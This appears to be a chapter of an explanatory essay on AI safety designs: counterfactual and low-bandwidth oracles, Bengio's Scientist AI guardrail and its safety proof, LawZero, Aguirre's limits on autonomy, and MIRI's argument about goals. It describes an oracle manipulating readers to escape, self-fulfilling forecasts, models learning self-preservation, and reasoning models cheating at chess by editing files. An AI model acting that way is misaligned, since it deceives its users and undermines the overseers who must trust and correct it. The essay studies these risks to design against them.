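An adviser on values, like a translator, turns text into text, but whether the two are comparable depends on how developers score the adviser. They can score a translation against one that a person has already written, so the reader's later actions don't affect the score. They could likewise train an adviser on what good counsellors have said. This training would give the adviser no more incentive to manipulate its clients than a translator has, although the adviser would copy any manipulation in the counsellors' advice.

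The comparison no longer works when the adviser is supposed to do better than the counsellors, because there are no finished answers to score it against. Scoring it on the client's later satisfaction would again reward it for influencing her.

### Oracles and answers that come true

AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. A perfectly confined oracle can still affect the world, but only through the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping, and can find some answer that would eventually lead people to release it.

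An oracle rewarded for accuracy can cause harm even if it has no goal of escaping. Suppose that depositors trust it and ask whether their bank will survive the month. If it predicts failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either answer would turn out to be accurate, so the reward does not favor the harmless one.

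A prediction can also make itself true by degrees. In an experiment with fictional companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke supposed that investors and customers react to a published profit forecast. If a company would have made a profit of f without any forecast, and the oracle predicts o, the actual profit is

0.7f + 0.6o

If a company would have made a profit of 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to forecast 10.5, a profit that the forecast itself helps to produce.

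### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask about something a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle answers, and a random device occasionally hides the answer.
3. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
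4. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

If F is the true value and o the answer, the reward can be written as

−I × (F − o)²

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is not. The penalty is smallest, on average, when o is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers gains the oracle nothing, because whenever there are readers its reward is zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing what can affect the reward. The actual state of the world after people read the answer can't, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

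In the experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast the profits of 26 companies this way. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but stayed above zero on published ones, because publication raised the profits. The method is also slow to gather training data, since the network learns only from hidden answers. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, collecting a thousand training examples takes about 100,000 questions.

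A forecast of what happens if nobody reads it is particularly useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. The ministry considering the lie-detecting earpiece wants to know what harm to expect if nobody warns it, so that it can prevent that harm. The paper also describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the oracle's model of the world, so people can read every real answer.

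However, the original design restricts what people can ask. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment works learns nothing unless someone tests the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict a world influenced by the second oracle's answer. For the earpiece, the ministry would have to decide without the forecast and wait years for a single training example.

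Another problem with value clarification is that many of its questions have no measurable answer. An oracle could predict whether the daughter choosing a care home will be satisfied in a year. It might also predict what she would conclude about her guilt after a year of thinking without its help, since she could report that later. Predicting her unaided conclusion would be a good way to keep the oracle from influencing her, but it would not correct any mistakes she made during that year.

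Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. It can handle some questions whose answers are hard to score. For example, a funder could ask which research project is most promising, pay for that project and a randomly chosen one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if the comparison is subjective. But people do read these answers, so they can be self-fulfilling. Answers that are safe separately might also be dangerous together, if two oracles each supply half of a longer message. And an oracle that could only name one of six care homes would not help the daughter understand what she wants from them.

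### Scientist AI

Both designs are meant to make the oracle's goal harmless. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes instead to build a capable system that has no goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe this proposal, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system generates theories that might explain the available observations. The other answers questions with probabilities based on how well the theories are supported, and should report uncertainty when there is little evidence.

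*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in more detail. Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people, so they may also learn to imitate people's drives, including self-preservation. A Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence that somebody said something. If a care home's manager writes that the residents are happy, the training data record that he wrote it, and the system must separately estimate whether it is true.

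Suppose the system starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are happy. The manager would write the sentence 95% of the time if they were, and 85% of the time if they were not, because he has rooms to fill. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the residents are happy is now

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

The manager's claim has hardly changed the estimate. An inspector's report would change it more, if inspectors seldom praise bad homes.

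The other main safeguard is never to reward predictions in training for what happens after people use them. Developers fix the data in advance and score the system only on how well it explains the data. They can add later observations for a new training run, but they can't choose between versions of the system based on their effects. The finished predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next. Ordinary language models start with fixed text too, but developers then usually train them on people's reactions, which this rule would forbid.

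### A broad check on narrow agents

Bengio and his colleagues propose three uses for such a system: helping scientists, assisting research on safer AI, and checking the actions of AI agents. The third could make narrow systems safer. For example, an agent that buys laboratory supplies and has information only about prices, stock and delivery times would not detect that three of its orders together could make a poison. A broad predictor could detect this and block the third order, without being able to place orders itself.

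The guardrail decides whether to block an action by comparing the chance of a specified harm if the action goes ahead with the chance if it doesn't. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If an order raises the chance of poisoning from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block the order.

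This arrangement would put general reasoning in one protective service and let the others stay narrow. It partly answers Dai, if somebody can build the general reasoner in time and people have good reason to trust it. It also assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. That is reasonable for a laboratory order but not for a warden, which can protect people only by raising an alarm.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. A Scientist AI could predict the consequences, but independent verification and operational controls would still be necessary. These safeguards seem sensible, especially while the case for trusting the predictor is theoretical.

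### How strong is the safety argument?

The 2026 paper offers a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Imagine all the predictors that a network might be before training, sorted into bands by how well they fit the training target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C the most that training can multiply the share within a band. At any point in training,

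probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones no more than 1,000 times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof is short, but nobody can directly compute either number, so the conclusion depends on informal arguments that both are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm on a large scale might require it to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 in 100 chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

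They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, without which the chance could be enormously higher. A predictor that underestimates the harm done by one kind of flattery could make the same mistake with every user, so a single gap in what it has learned might account for all 10,000. The argument that C is small is more convincing, because the training doesn't reward causing harm.

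The argument also doesn't cover misuse, the safety of agents built around the predictor, or interactions between several predictors, all of which matter for a world of services. It assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if its predictions were ideal, although many individually acceptable answers might add up to serious harm. For value clarification, the most important gap is that the accuracy guarantee covers only claims that are definitely true or false. "The daughter will regret this choice" is such a claim, at least roughly. "Guilt is a good reason to look after him" may not be, and Bengio and colleagues say the design isn't guaranteed to find the moral truth.

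Honesty may also fail to carry over from training to new questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. Developers can't see what an opaque system considers probable, so they can only reward true answers, and a system trained this way may be dishonest about questions unlike those in its training. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to state the intermediate claims behind a considered answer and give each a probability, so that people can examine them. They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because the system might also rely on something it can't put into words.

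### What exists so far

In June 2025, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to build Scientist AI. Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

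The 2026 paper sets out what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The one experiment on LawZero's research page in November 2026 tested existing language models, not Scientist AI. In it, models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily identify which sentence the researchers had associated with a disturbance in the model's internal activity. That result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is being trained.

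In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio described two kinds of test. LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain existing models to behave more like a Scientist AI, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees. These tests could show fairly soon whether the method makes models more honest without making them less capable.

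Training a leading model this way would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million. Critics mentioned in the interview's summary worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Dai's ordering problem applies here too, because capable agents are already in use without the general reasoner that might check them.

### Does a good answer require an agent?

Answering hard questions often requires choosing what to investigate. Bengio and his colleagues reply that a system can design experiments by calculating which result would be most informative. Suppose two theories about why the earpiece misjudges older speakers are equally likely. A test is useless if both theories predict the same result. If one theory gives a certain result a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the test would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the one bit needed to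 settle the question. The system can pick the test with the highest value without wanting to change the world.

This reply works well for a laboratory with a list of possible tests. A long investigation also involves deciding which theories deserve attention, when to give up on one, and what is worth the resources. In the proposed design, ordinary program code handles these choices, using probabilities from the predictor. People can inspect the code's rules, which should make the choices easier to control, though Ngo would presumably expect a system that learned the whole process to investigate better.

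People can also turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. An honest predictor could make a bad plan more effective by truthfully reporting which version is least likely to alarm anyone. Bengio intends to build an agent from the predictor because customers want one. The agent would query the predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. He told Wiblin that he expects similar guarantees to hold for this version, but he accepts that someone could remove the guardrail. He now thinks people are more likely to use AI to seize power than to lose control of it by accident.

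An honest prediction can still influence its readers. The 2025 proposal suggests asking what would happen if the Scientist AI did not exist, as the counterfactual oracle does. In the 2026 version, the predictor can estimate what would happen after each possible announcement, and the surrounding code looks for one that would come true. Both "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" would come true if announced, and the code could pick the safer one by a published rule. This is better than leaving the choice to an oracle's reward, but the rule then helps determine whether the bank survives. Someone has to make a similar choice when the daughter asks whether she will regret moving her father, if the answer affects how she feels.

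### Avoiding the combination

In his essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against society building AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once, and in favour of AI that remains a human tool. In his view, a system can be strong in one or two of these respects as long as it is limited in another. The table roughly classifies some examples.

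| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Moderate |
| MegaSyn, the molecule designer | Low | Low | High in its field |
| Scientist AI, as proposed | Low | High | High |
| Leading general-purpose model used as an agent | High | High | High |

This approach is attractive because it doesn't require every system to be narrow. An adviser that helps people clarify their values could be general and intelligent if people still made all the decisions. Its weakness is that autonomy is easy to add later, so a regulator who approved a model would also have to monitor what people built around it. The rule also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool like MegaSyn, which has only one of the three properties.

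In *Chapter 8*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prohibit some developments, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage powerful general systems. Prohibitions need clear definitions and practical enforcement, so he emphasises computing power. Officials can count specialised chips much more easily than measure autonomy. The chips could report their location, limit how fast a model runs, or stop working unless someone renewed a licence for a set amount of computation.

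### Does capability bring goals with it?

*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way. MIRI also expects AI to pass the human level quickly, as Go programs did, so there may be little time to study systems only slightly more capable than people.

Nate Soares of MIRI made a version of the argument in 2023. Long and difficult tasks involve obstacles that nobody foresaw. A system that develops a new drug may find that its first theory is wrong, a key test doesn't work and a supplier has closed. To succeed, it has to keep noticing when its plan has failed and finding another way to the same result. Soares would say that such a system *wants* the result, meaning that its behaviour keeps moving towards that result, whether or not it feels anything.

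This argument is strong for systems that carry out long projects but weaker for translation, which ends before any obstacle can arise in the world. Persistence can also stay within a task, as in a Go program that changes its plan after every move but plans only moves on the board. The difficult case is a question that takes as much work as a project, such as proving a hard theorem, where a system must abandon failed approaches and keep returning to the same goal. Bengio and colleagues would put that persistence in code people can read and have the predictor judge one step at a time. Soares's argument implies that a predictor good enough to supply the crucial steps may already be doing much of the steering toward the goal internally.

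The experiments so far don't settle the disagreement. Leela Chess Zero, a narrow system, looks ahead internally but has shown no aims outside chess. General reasoning models have cheated at chess by editing files, but their developers had trained them by rewarding results, a method Scientist AI would avoid.

If MIRI is right, what the third row of the table describes may become impossible as intelligence increases, and keeping people in charge of the actions would not be enough. Limits on computing power would still help, because they restrict how intelligent a system becomes, whether or not it was designed as an agent. They would also limit how capable an adviser on values could be.
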